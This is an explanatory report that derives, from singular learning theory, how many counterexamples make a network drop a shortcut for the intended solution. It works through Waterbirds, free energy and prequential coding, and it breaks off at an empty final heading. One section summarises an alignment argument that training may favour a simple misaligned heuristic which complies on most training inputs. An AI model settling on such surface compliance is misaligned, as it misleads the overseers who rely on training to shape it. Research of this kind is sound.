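# How many counterexamples break a shortcut: critical counts predicted from loss and complexity gaps

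## Shortcuts, minority groups and free energy

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to learn an easy pattern that usually accompanies the right answer in their training data, instead of the often harder pattern their designers intended. A standard dataset for studying it is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made each image by cutting a bird out of a photograph from one collection and pasting it onto a scene from another, either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The other 5% of each group appear on the opposite background, about 240 of the 4,795 training images in total.

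A network whose output depended only on the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right. To get the other 5% right, it has to use the bird, and telling a gull from a sparrow is presumably a harder computation than telling a lake from a forest.

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A *shortcut solution* is a setting of the weights that predicts the label from an easy feature (here the background) that is usually, but not always, right. An *intended solution* is a setting that uses the feature the designers want (here the bird) and also works where the shortcut fails. The terms follow *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which also points out that which solution counts as "intended" depends on the observer, since nothing in the mathematics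 marks either one as the good one.

In their toy example, they trained a small network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. At least three rules fit these data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved around. No training picture had a star in a moon's corner, so nothing in the data favored shape over location.

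Unlike the stars and moons, Waterbirds gives a model a reason to prefer the intended solution to the shortcut, because it includes 240 pictures whose background doesn't match the label. A *shortcut-breaking example*, or counterexample, is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label and the intended solution gives the right one. Almost all of the 240 qualify. A few may not, because the dataset has some labelling errors. If a photograph labelled "landbird" really shows a waterbird on a water background, both the bird and the background point to "waterbird", which disagrees with the label, so the picture isn't a counterexample. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels.

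### Groups, and why the average hides them

Researchers sort examples into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write a group as a pair (y, a), where y is the label and a is the "spurious attribute", a feature that correlates with the label but is not what makes the label true. Waterbirds has four groups, and in two of them (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) the background does not match the bird. The *minority group* is the set of examples in which the usual pairing is reversed, so in Waterbirds it includes both mismatched combinations.

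The second standard task, CelebA, uses portraits of celebrities. The label is hair colour (blond or dark), the shortcut feature is gender, and the rarest combination is blond men. The correlation between hair colour and gender was already in the photographs. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues could choose how many waterbirds to put on land, and they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, but they could not create more photographs of blond men for CelebA.

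*Worst-group accuracy* is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It reveals failures that average accuracy can hide. If the test average weights the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do for Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

*Average-loss training* (empirical risk minimisation) is the ordinary way to train a network. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on each example, and training lowers the mean loss over the training set. It usually does this by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes to the network's weights, each computed from a small random batch of examples. Every image counts equally, so the mismatched 5% of images get 5% of the weight in the mean. Ye and colleagues observe that when the attribute tracks the label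 closely and is easier to learn, average-loss training tends to produce a model that relies on the attribute. Sagawa and colleagues built their datasets to test a different objective, which directly minimises the loss of the worst group but requires group labels. Average-loss training penalises the shortcut only through its loss on the counterexamples.

"Easier to learn" is too vague to predict how much loss is enough to break a shortcut. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to measure a solution's ease of learning and its errors in the same units.

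### From loss to free energy

The loss here is *log loss*, which is −log p for an example where the network gives probability p to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A coin-flip guess between two labels has a loss of 0.69 nats. A network that gives 95% to the right label has a loss of 0.05, and one that gives 95% to the wrong label has a loss of 3.0, about sixty times as much.

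L(w) is the average log loss of the weights w over n training examples, so the total loss is n·L(w). Because logarithms turn products into sums, exp(−n·L(w)) is the probability that this one setting of the weights gives to all n labels together.

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner keeps all of them and spreads probability over them. It starts from a *prior* φ(w), a distribution over weights chosen before any data come in. For a neural network one might take an independent bell curve for each weight, which resembles the random numbers with which engineers start training. The data then reweight it. Settings that gave the labels a high probability gain and the rest lose, and the result is the *posterior*, which is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·L(w)). To make the posterior add up to one, divide by the total:

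Z = ∫ exp(−n·L(w)) φ(w) dw

Z is itself a probability, the one that the model as a whole gives to the data, averaged over every setting of the weights according to the prior. The *free energy* is

F = −log Z

which is the definition that Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works with. The name comes from physics, where the same integral describes a material at a given temperature. In information theory the quantity is a code length, as Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes: divide F by 0.69 and you have the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the images, the network's architecture and the prior. Low free energy means that the model compresses the labels well.

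We can also take the integral over only part of the weight space, which gives each region its own free energy. The posterior odds between two regions depend only on the difference between their free energies. A region whose free energy is 5 nats lower than another's holds about 150 times as much posterior probability.

A region's free energy is the sum of two terms, both in nats, one for how badly its weights fit the data and one for how little of the prior it holds. In a made-up example, region A holds a tenth of the prior, and its weights give the data a probability of e⁻²⁰. Region B holds a ten-thousandth of the prior, but its weights fit better and give the data a probability of e⁻¹⁰. The free energy of A is 20 + 2.3 = 22.3 nats, where 2.3 is minus the natural logarithm of one tenth. That of B is 10 + 9.2 = 19.2 nats. So B has about 22 times as much posterior probability as A, even though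 it has a thousandth as much prior probability. If B had fitted better by only 5 nats, A would have had more posterior probability.

### Basin volume as a measure of complexity

The regions in that example had fixed sizes and uniform fit, which real regions don't. Around any good solution lies a basin of weights that do almost as well, and how much of it counts as "good" depends on how fussy one is. The *local learning coefficient*, written λ, describes this dependence. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as follows. Take a solution at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. (The loss here is the expected loss over the whole distribution of examples, not just the training sample.) As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and it does so roughly as a power:

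V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly.

Two losses with two weights each, x and y, show the difference. The first is x²+y², a round bowl. The weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the area is proportional to ε and λ is 1. The second is x²y². It is zero whenever x is zero and also whenever y is zero, so its floor is a cross made of the two axes, and the low-loss region is a thickened cross. Inside the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, which has an area of 4, the areas are:

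| Tolerance ε | Area with x²+y² below ε | Area with x²y² below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of a hundred, the disc shrinks by a factor of a hundred. The cross shrinks by about six, then by about seven, and in the limit by ten, which is the square root of a hundred. So its λ is 1/2. (The approach to ten is slow because the exact area, 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), has an extra logarithm in it. Watanabe's theory keeps track of such logarithms with a second number, the multiplicity.)

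The same cross can arise in a neural network. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weight y and outgoing weight x, so that it contributes x times y to the output. If the best contribution is zero, the squared error is proportional to x²y². Setting either weight to zero switches the unit off and leaves the other weight free to take any value, so the zero-error points form a cross. More generally, a solution that leaves parts of the network unused has many free directions around it, and in this sense a flat basin is a simple one. In a typical network, one would expect a background-only solution to leave more unused than a solution that also recognises birds, and hence to have the lower λ, but no theorem guarantees this for a given network.

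Lau and colleagues also express the connection to simplicity in bits. Specifying a point in the basin to within a tolerance ε takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, and λ is the number of additional bits needed each time you halve the tolerance. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview by Filan, Murfet gives an example with spare parameters. If a model has ten weights but the loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, two directions are free and λ is 8/2 = 4. Neural networks combine such free directions with crosses and more complicated shapes. Statisticians call such models *singular*, which gives the theory its name. The classical theorems that rely on bowl-shaped minima fail for them.

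Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling, because volumes in a space of millions of dimensions can't be measured directly. Starting from a trained network, they let the weights move randomly nearby, with one pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point, and record how far the average loss rises above its starting value. The estimate is that rise times n/log n, so λ is small if random changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true λ is known from theory. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with a lower estimated λ. The complexity of a solution therefore depends partly on the training settings, and comparisons between two solutions should hold those settings fixed.

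### Watanabe's expansion

The free energy of a region combines fit with volume, and λ describes how volume behaves. Watanabe's central theorem connects them. In words: with n examples, the free energy is about n times the loss of the best solution, plus λ times the logarithm of n. In symbols, with w₀ for the best weights,

F ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ log n

The formula omits a log log n term, which vanishes when the multiplicity is one, and a random remainder that does not grow with n.

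The λ log n term comes from the volume of weights whose loss is close to the best. In the integral for Z, weights whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n contribute little, because exp(−n·L) suppresses them. The weights within about 1/n of the best have volume V(1/n), which scales as (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. For the bowl x²+y², where λ = 1, the integral of exp(−n(x²+y²)) over the plane is exactly π/n, and minus its logarithm is log n minus a constant, which matches the formula. For bowl-shaped minima in general, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models of different sizes.

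The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. At the size of Waterbirds, log n is 8.5, so each unit of λ adds 8.5 nats to the free energy. CelebA has 162,770 training images, 34 times as many, which raises the contribution of each unit of λ to only 12 nats but makes a given difference in average loss contribute 34 times as much. Complexity can therefore outweigh fit only when the dataset is small.

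The asymptotic formula may not be reliable with only a few thousand images. Watanabe's proof needs some technical conditions. One of them, on the variance of the loss differences, can fail when the model is singular and no setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, as is the case for most real image classifiers. A more practical objection comes from the LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, which considers a small network learning to output zero. Most of the ways in which that network could deviate from zero affect the loss so little that they matter only at astronomically large n. Until then, the measured λ stays well below the theoretical one. Watanabe and a commenter pointed out that the post had overstated the theoretical value in its example. The post's author accepted the correction, which narrows the gap, but held that the basic problem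 remains. If so, a λ estimated at the actual size of the dataset is a better guide than one derived from the geometry of the large-n limit.

### Two solutions inside one network

Statisticians normally use formulas like Watanabe's to compare separate models, say a straight line and a cubic. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply it to different regions of the weight space of one network, an idea that goes back to Watanabe. Each region α has its own best weights, with their own loss and their own λ:

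F(α) ≈ n·L(α) + λ(α) log n + c(α)

The constant c(α) covers what the two main terms leave out, including how much of the prior lies in the region. Most of the posterior lies in the region with the lowest total. Chen and colleagues call this *internal model selection*, in which possible solutions within a single network are compared as a statistician would compare models.

Suppose one region surrounds the shortcut solution and the other surrounds the intended solution. The shortcut has the higher loss, because of the counterexamples, and (if the expectation about unused parts holds) the lower λ. Call the difference in average loss per example the *loss gap*, and the intended solution's λ minus the shortcut's the *complexity gap*, Δλ. If we ignore the constants, the posterior puts more weight on the shortcut, despite its higher loss, as long as n times the loss gap is smaller than Δλ log n.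 Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, see a danger for AI alignment here, because training data that single out the intended behaviour perfectly may still leave most of the posterior on a simpler and worse one.

In the usual account, the distribution of examples stays fixed and n grows until, at some critical sample size, the posterior moves from the simple region to the accurate one. With Waterbirds, one can also keep the number of photographs fixed and widen the loss gap by moving more of the birds onto the wrong background. Chen and colleagues mention transitions caused by changing the distribution but do not study them. These transitions are somewhat more complicated because λ also depends on the distribution.

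All of this concerns the posterior, but in practice image classifiers are trained with SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the step from the posterior to SGD as a hypothesis, and Murfet tells Filan that it has no rigorous justification at present. Chen and colleagues describe one way it could fail. If a high ridge of loss separates the two regions, the posterior can move from one to the other while a network in training stays where it is. Still, the theory predicts how many shortcut-breaking examples it takes for the posterior to favour the intended solution, which the general claim that networks favour easy features does not. The question is whether real networks switch at that number.

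## Deriving the critical count

The critical count, m*, is the number of shortcut-breaking examples at which the shortcut and the intended solution have equal free energy. To find it, write Watanabe's expansion once for the region around the shortcut (S) and once for the region around the intended solution (I), and set the two equal:

n·L(S) + λ(S) log n + c(S) = n·L(I) + λ(I) log n + c(I)

Then move the losses to the left and everything else to the right:

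n·[L(S) − L(I)] = [λ(I) − λ(S)] log n + [c(I) − c(S)]

The bracket on the left is the loss gap, ΔL. On the right, the first bracket is the complexity gap, Δλ, and the second is the difference between the constants, Δc. So the crossover is at

n·ΔL = Δλ log n + Δc

The left side is the total number of nats by which the intended solution fits the training labels better than the shortcut does. The right side is the number of nats that the intended solution's extra complexity adds to its free energy. The posterior favours the intended solution when the left side is larger.

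### A simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this comparison to AI alignment. They assume that the lower-order terms of the two regions cancel, so that Δc drops out, and they conclude that the posterior prefers the simpler solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

Since n/log n increases with n (for n above 3), it crosses the right side only once. With a complexity gap of 20 and a loss gap of 0.01 nats per example, the right side is 2,000, and n/log n reaches 2,000 at about 19,800 examples. As n passes that count, the larger share of the posterior shifts from the simple solution to the complex one.

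Their simple solution is misaligned and their complex solution is aligned. They picture alignment training as giving a model a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together point to a single way of behaving. A network may need many effective parameters to follow all of it, including the edge cases and fine moral distinctions, but far fewer to learn a heuristic that complies on most training inputs. They also point out that engineers often prune a model or round its weights to run it on a phone or a robot, and that this tends to trade performance for lower complexity, which favours the heuristic even more.

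They offer this as a proof of concept, and they don't estimate Δλ or the loss gap for any aligned or misaligned model. The closest they come to evidence from ordinary training is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Those networks first approached a solution with a low estimated λ and later left it for one with a higher λ, much as the posterior would if the number of examples were growing. This comparison treats training steps as if they were examples, which Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) refuse to do in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. A training run has a fixed dataset, so in their view the theory can be used to predict which solution the posterior prefers for that dataset, but when SGD moves from one solution to the other depends on optimisation. A critical count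 is a number of examples in a dataset, so it doesn't depend on the analogy with training steps, though it does depend on SGD ending up at the solution the posterior prefers.

### Splitting the loss gap by group

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues express the loss gap as a single average. To convert their critical sample size into a critical number of counterexamples, we have to split that average by group. We derived the split and the resulting figures for this report, and they have no published source.

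Suppose m of the n training examples are shortcut-breaking. On each of these, the shortcut's loss is higher than the intended solution's by δ nats. On each of the other n − m examples, the ordinary ones, the shortcut's loss is lower by g nats, where g may be zero or negative. The total loss gap is then mδ − (n−m)g, and the crossover equation becomes

mδ = Δλ log n + Δc + (n−m)g

or, solved for m,

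m* = (Δλ log n + Δc + n·g) / (δ + g)

The worked figures use Δλ = 20 and Δc = 0. If both basins were ordinary bowls, this Δλ would mean that the intended solution constrains 40 more weights than the shortcut. The value 20 is made up, but small enough to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

In the first example, both solutions have fixed confidence, and each gives 88% probability to the label its feature points to. On an ordinary image the bird and the background point to the same label, so the two losses are equal and g is zero. On a counterexample the intended solution gives the correct label 88% probability and the shortcut gives it 12%, so their log losses differ by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2 nats. With δ = 2 the formula reduces to m* = 10 log n. The critical count is then 69 counterexamples in a dataset of 1,000, 92 in 10,000 and 138 in 1,000,000, so it only doubles when the dataset grows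 a thousandfold.

Adding ordinary data can make the posterior switch back to the shortcut. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 100 counterexamples, the counterexamples add 200 nats to the shortcut's free energy and complexity adds 184 nats to the intended solution's, so the posterior favours the intended solution. If we add 990,000 ordinary images and no counterexamples, the shortcut's penalty stays at 200 nats but the complexity term rises to 276, so the posterior favours the shortcut again.

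A fixed confidence of 88% is not the best that a background-only rule can do, however. Its loss is lowest if its confidence matches the frequency with which the background is right, which means giving probability m/n to the label that the background points away from. Watanabe's expansion uses the lowest loss in each region. So this hedging shortcut is the one to put into the formula, unless something in the network or its training keeps the confidence fixed. Its total loss is

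m log(n/m) + (n−m) log(n/(n−m)) = n·H(m/n)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy, in nats, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the intended solution gives nearly full probability to every correct label, its own loss is close to zero, and the crossover is where n·H(m/n) equals 20 log n. Solving this numerically gives an m* of about 31 at n = 1,000, 27 at 10,000 and 24 at 1,000,000.

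The count now falls as the dataset grows. Each counterexample adds roughly 1 + log(n/m) nats to a hedging shortcut's loss, because the shortcut assigns less probability to exceptions when they are rarer. At the critical count, this is 4.5 nats with 1,000 examples and almost 12 with a million. The added loss per counterexample and the complexity term both grow with log n, so their ratio levels off, and in very large datasets m* approaches Δλ, or one counterexample for each unit of λ.

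We can also start from a known number of counterexamples and calculate the largest complexity gap they can overcome. Waterbirds has about 240 mismatched training images, which give a hedging background rule a total loss of about 950 nats. Since log n is 8.5, the posterior favours a rule that recognises the bird if its λ is less than about 112 higher. With a tenth of the images and the same 5% mismatch (24 in 480), the limit would be about 15. A background rule that is right 95% of the time is therefore much harder to beat in the smaller dataset.

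### A count or a proportion

We have assumed so far that the shortcut has no advantage on ordinary examples, but it might well have one. Some of the birds in Waterbirds are presumably small or partly hidden, while the background takes up most of the picture, so a background rule could have slightly lower loss on images where both features agree. If this advantage is g = 0.01 nats per image and δ = 2 as before, m* is about 141 at n = 10,000 and about 5,100 at n = 1,000,000.

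| Training examples | Fixed confidence, g = 0 | Hedging shortcut | Fixed confidence, g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 (6.9%) | 31 (3.1%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| 10,000 | 92 (0.92%) | 27 (0.27%) | 141 (1.4%) |
| 1,000,000 | 138 (0.014%) | 24 (0.0024%) | 5,100 (0.51%) |

In the last column, the threshold changes from a count to a proportion. As n grows, n·g outgrows Δλ log n, and m*/n approaches g/(δ+g), which is 0.5% here. The change happens near n = 19,800, where the two terms are about equal. If two research groups studied the same pair of solutions, a group with a few thousand images would therefore report the number of counterexamples that breaks the shortcut, while a group with a few million would report a percentage.

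Below that 0.5%, the shortcut has the lower average loss, so the complexity gap doesn't matter. More data from the same mix would only move more posterior probability to the shortcut. A similar floor appears if the intended feature is misleading in some share of the images and both solutions hedge. No amount of data then favours the intended solution unless the shortcut is wrong more often than the intended feature.

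This makes the prediction harder to refute than it looks. If an experimenter trains on datasets of several sizes and finds the same critical percentage in each, the theory could be wrong, or g could be positive. To tell which, the experimenter needs to measure δ and g separately, for instance by comparing a network that relies on the shortcut with one that relies on the intended feature, using the same images for both. A critical percentage that stays constant while g is zero or negative would be evidence against the formula.

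### How sharp the switch is

The posterior odds of the intended solution against the shortcut are the exponential of the difference between their free energies:

odds = exp[mδ − (n−m)g − Δλ log n − Δc]

If n stays fixed and one ordinary example becomes a counterexample, the exponent rises by δ + g. When g is zero, each replacement therefore multiplies the odds by e^δ. Moving the odds from 1:9 to 9:1 takes a factor of 81, whose natural logarithm is 4.4, so the whole transition takes about 4.4/δ more counterexamples. With δ = 2, that is 2.2 counterexamples, compared with a critical count of 92 in a dataset of 10,000. For a hedging shortcut in a dataset of that size, one more counterexample adds 5.9 nats, which exceeds the 4.4 needed for the whole transition.

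This width doesn't depend on n. For a Bayesian learner, a plot of reliance on the intended feature against the number of counterexamples should look like a step.

Averaged over several datasets, though, the step would look like a slope, because δ is an average and real images vary around it. A sparrow pasted onto open ocean should raise the shortcut's loss more than one pasted onto a lake with a wooded shore, which looks partly like a land background. Suppose the extra loss on a counterexample has a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the difference between the two losses on an ordinary image has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 92 counterexamples, the counterexamples contribute a random error of √92 ≈ 9.6 nats to the total, and the ordinary images contribute about 0.1·√10,000 = 10 nats. Combined, these errors come to about 14 nats, equivalent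 to 7 counterexamples. The switch is still sharp within each dataset, but it happens at a different m from one dataset to the next. The share of datasets in which the intended solution wins would climb from 10% to 90% over about 18 counterexamples, instead of 2.2.

The ordinary images become the larger source of noise as the dataset grows. With a million of them, they contribute 100 nats of noise, or 50 counterexamples, around a critical count of only 138. Random sampling adds more noise if the experimenter fixes the proportion of counterexamples rather than their number. When the expected number is 92, the actual number has a standard deviation of almost 10. Chen and colleagues often replace the loss on the sample with the expected loss when they compare regions, which removes this noise from the prediction but not from an experiment. A gradual curve is therefore weak evidence against a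 sharp transition, unless it comes from a single dataset to which the experimenter adds counterexamples one by one.

### Free energy as the cost of learning in sequence

We derived the complexity term from a volume. We can also derive it from the mistakes a learner makes as it learns, which explains what the 184 nats in the 10,000-image example consist of.

Let a Bayesian learner go through the training examples one at a time. It predicts each label from the image and from all the earlier examples, then sees the label and updates its posterior. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of all n labels is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Minus the logarithm of the whole product is the free energy, and it is also the sum of the log losses:

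F = Σ −log p(label i | image i, examples 1 to i−1)

Free energy is therefore exactly the total loss from predicting each label from the ones before it. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same result one example at a time, showing that the free energy of N+1 examples equals the free energy of N examples plus the log loss on the new label.

Statisticians call this *prequential* coding, short for "predictive sequential", an idea that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to Dawid in 1984. The sender transmits labels to a receiver who has the images and an identical learner. The sender encodes the first label using the learner's prediction, both sides update their learners on that label, and the process repeats for each remaining label. Better predictions make the message shorter. The receiver ends up with the labels and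 the same trained model, without any weights being sent. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the matching identity, that code length equals accumulated log loss for any probability distribution over sequences. In this sense, the *description length* of the labels is the free energy in bits.

A model with a single weight shows where the logarithm comes from. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the probability that a label is "waterbird", with a uniform prior, and suppose every label is "waterbird". After k labels, the learner gives the next one a probability of (k+1)/(k+2). The first three predictions are therefore 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, with losses of 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 nats. The product of the first n predictions is 1/(n+1), because nearly all the factors cancel, so the free energy is log(n+1). The best weight, w = 1, has zero loss, so all of log(n+1) is complexity,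 with λ = 1. The volume definition also gives λ = 1, because the weights whose loss is below ε fill an interval of length about ε, just under 1. After 1,000 labels the total is 6.9 nats, and half of it comes from the first 31.

The same holds in general. The appendix of *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) states that the Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data is the average increase in free energy from one more example. When n goes up by one, λ log n goes up by about λ/n, so the learner's expected loss is higher than that of the best weights by about this amount, because the data haven't yet determined which weights are best. Adding up λ/1, λ/2, λ/3 and so on gives back λ log n, apart from a constant. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the gap between the sequential total and the loss of the final model *regret*, and *A Compression Perspective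 on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate the final model's description length.

Suppose one such learner is confined to the region around the shortcut and another to the region around the intended solution. With Δλ = 20, the second learner, which has to learn about birds, predicts worse than the first by about 20/k nats on the k-th example, apart from any difference in loss between the two regions' best weights. This adds up to 184 nats, or 266 bits, by the 10,000th example. The first learner, which looks only at backgrounds, learns quickly but keeps losing an extra δ on every counterexample. The critical count is the number of counterexamples at which the two learners' total extra losses are equal. The timing of the counterexamples doesn't matter, because the probability of the full set of labels is the same in any order.

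Researchers can compute a version of this code for real networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports sending the labels of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, in 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of the uncompressed length. The method retrains a network from scratch at chosen points and predicts with a single set of weights instead of a posterior, so its total only approximates the free energy. For regular models (those with bowl-shaped minima) with k parameters, the tutorial gives an excess of (k/2) log n for a code that uses one best-fitting set of parameters at each step. This equals the λ log n of a bowl, but the result doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

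Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) derive λ log n differently in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using a two-part code in which the sender transmits a rounded version of the model and then the data encoded with that model. Finer rounding shortens the encoded data but lengthens the description of the model. The total is shortest when the model is rounded to within about 1/n in loss, and they prove that the excess length is then λ log n, with a log log n correction. They also compressed language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that those with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. When they compressed by rounding the weights, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This supports interpreting λ as description length in networks far too large for anyone to compute the true λ.

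A code of this kind need not be the shortest possible. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) compare the free energy with the Solomonoff code, which draws on every program that could have produced the data and gives short programs the most weight. They prove that for any computable model that satisfies Watanabe's conditions, the Solomonoff code length is at most n times the best loss plus λ log n, up to lower-order terms. So λ log n is an upper limit on the ideal description length. An intended solution that takes a long code to specify among a network's weights might still have a very short program.

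### What the equation takes for granted

The crossover equation holds only when n is large. In the sequential picture, it implies that the learner of the intended solution does worse by 20 nats on the first example, although a coin-flip guess between two labels loses only 0.69. If we cap the difference at 0.69 nats per example, the first 29 examples contribute 20 nats in all, and the total is about 47 nats below 20 log n. With δ = 2, that lowers the critical count in a dataset of 10,000 from 92 to about 69. This correction is crude, but it shows that a Δc of several dozen nats is not unusual when Δλ is 20.

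The prior also contributes to Δc. Under a normal prior with standard deviation one, large weights are improbable, and a solution's free energy includes half the sum of its squared weights. Chen and colleagues work this out for two solutions of a network that compresses six features into two dimensions. The predicted critical sample size is about 327 without the constants and about 380 with them. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study Bayesian inference over the codes of simple computers. They expect the constants and the log log n terms to play a significant role there too, and describe the emphasis on λ as a starting point for the theory. When δ is known, the constants shift m* by Δc/δ, whatever the size of the dataset.

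The equation also compares only two solutions. A network can instead use both the bird and the background, or keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. If neither feature is perfect, using both will usually give a lower loss than using either alone. Chen and colleagues distinguish a local transition, in which two regions swap ranks by free energy, from a global one, in which the region at the top of the posterior changes. The critical count m* marks a local transition, so the shortcut and the intended solution may swap ranks there while a third solution has more of the posterior than either. If a path of low loss connects the two, along which the network relies progressively less on the background and more on the bird, there may be no separate regions to compare. The posterior could then shift gradually from one solution to the other as m grows.

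The most doubtful assumption is that λ stays constant as the mix of data changes. Lau and colleagues note that λ depends on the data distribution, which changes when counterexamples are added. Consider a solution that uses the background on ordinary images and needs additional weights only to correct the counterexamples. Small errors in those weights raise the loss only on the m counterexamples, not on all n examples. In directions where the loss is bowl-shaped, the weights' contribution to the free energy then grows with log m instead of log n. With Δλ = 20 and δ = 2, the critical count would be about 36 at every dataset size. If all the images constrained the additional weights, it would be 92 for 10,000 examples. A solution that recognises the bird in every image is closer to this second case. Real networks could be anywhere in between.

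Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measured how the data mix affects λ in a task with two competing solutions. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. A network can solve the task by checking the nesting or by checking only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules agreed on every string in the training data, so there were no counterexamples and the loss gap was zero. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them raised the estimated λ of the networks that checked nesting and barely changed that of the counting networks. All 100 networks trained on the new mix learned to count. Average accuracy on strings where the rules disagree was 0.004 for these networks, compared with 0.31 for networks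 trained on the original data.

Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets instead should have raised the λ of the counting solution, but it lowered λ for both solutions, and far more for the nesting solution. The complexity gap still moved in the direction Wang and Murfet wanted, and average accuracy rose to 0.50. So changing the mix can move Δλ far enough to decide which solution wins, and its effect on each λ is hard to predict. If an experimenter estimates Δλ only once, on data without counterexamples, the m* predicted from it could be well off for this reason alone. It would be safer to re-estimate both coefficients at each mix close to the suspected crossover.

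## When the network memorises the exceptions

A large network can keep the background rule and memorise the mismatched training images individually, much as a child learns the regular past tense and memorises exceptions such as "went" and "ate". On Waterbirds, such a network classifies all 4,795 training images correctly but still labels a new image of a gull in a forest as a landbird.

This third solution, the shortcut plus memorised exceptions, has a training loss close to zero. So does an intended solution that recognises every bird, which means the loss gap between the two vanishes and only their complexity separates them. A memorising solution has no fixed λ, though, because every new exception adds to its complexity. So let r be the number of nats that storing one exception adds to the free energy. The intended solution wins when

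m·r > Δλ log n + Δc

and the critical count becomes

m* = (Δλ log n + Δc) / r

This is the two-solution formula for g = 0, with r replacing δ, the extra loss on a counterexample. With the earlier figures (Δλ = 20, Δc = 0 and 10,000 images), m* is 92 if storing an exception takes 2 nats and 368 if it takes half a nat. The fewer nats a network needs to store each exception, the more counterexamples it takes to make it give up the shortcut. If r is larger than δ, storing an exception adds more nats than getting it wrong, so the formula should use the smaller of r and δ.

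Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured a crossover of this kind in a task without a shortcut. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which a network can do by memorising sums or by learning a general rule. They then compared the parameter norm (the length of the weight vector) needed to reach a given confidence. This norm grew with the dataset for networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, but stayed the same for networks that had learned the rule. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs a smaller norm than the rule does.

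To find the critical size, Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had learned the rule on smaller subsets of the data. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This would make sense if stronger weight decay raises the penalty for the rule and for memorisation by the same factor. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size ended with middling accuracy, apparently because the networks mixed the two solutions. The critical size also varied with the random starting weights.

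Cullen and colleagues found a matching pattern in networks learning modular addition, where the estimated λ peaked while the networks were still memorising and fell as they began to generalise. It is less clear from their formulas which solution has the higher λ. For one of the networks they trained, the formula for memorising gives a λ of at most 27,000, while the one for the general rule gives 81,000, unless the network uses only about a third of its hidden units. But the memorising formula leaves out the first layer's weights because it treats them as frozen, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

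### How cheap memorising can be

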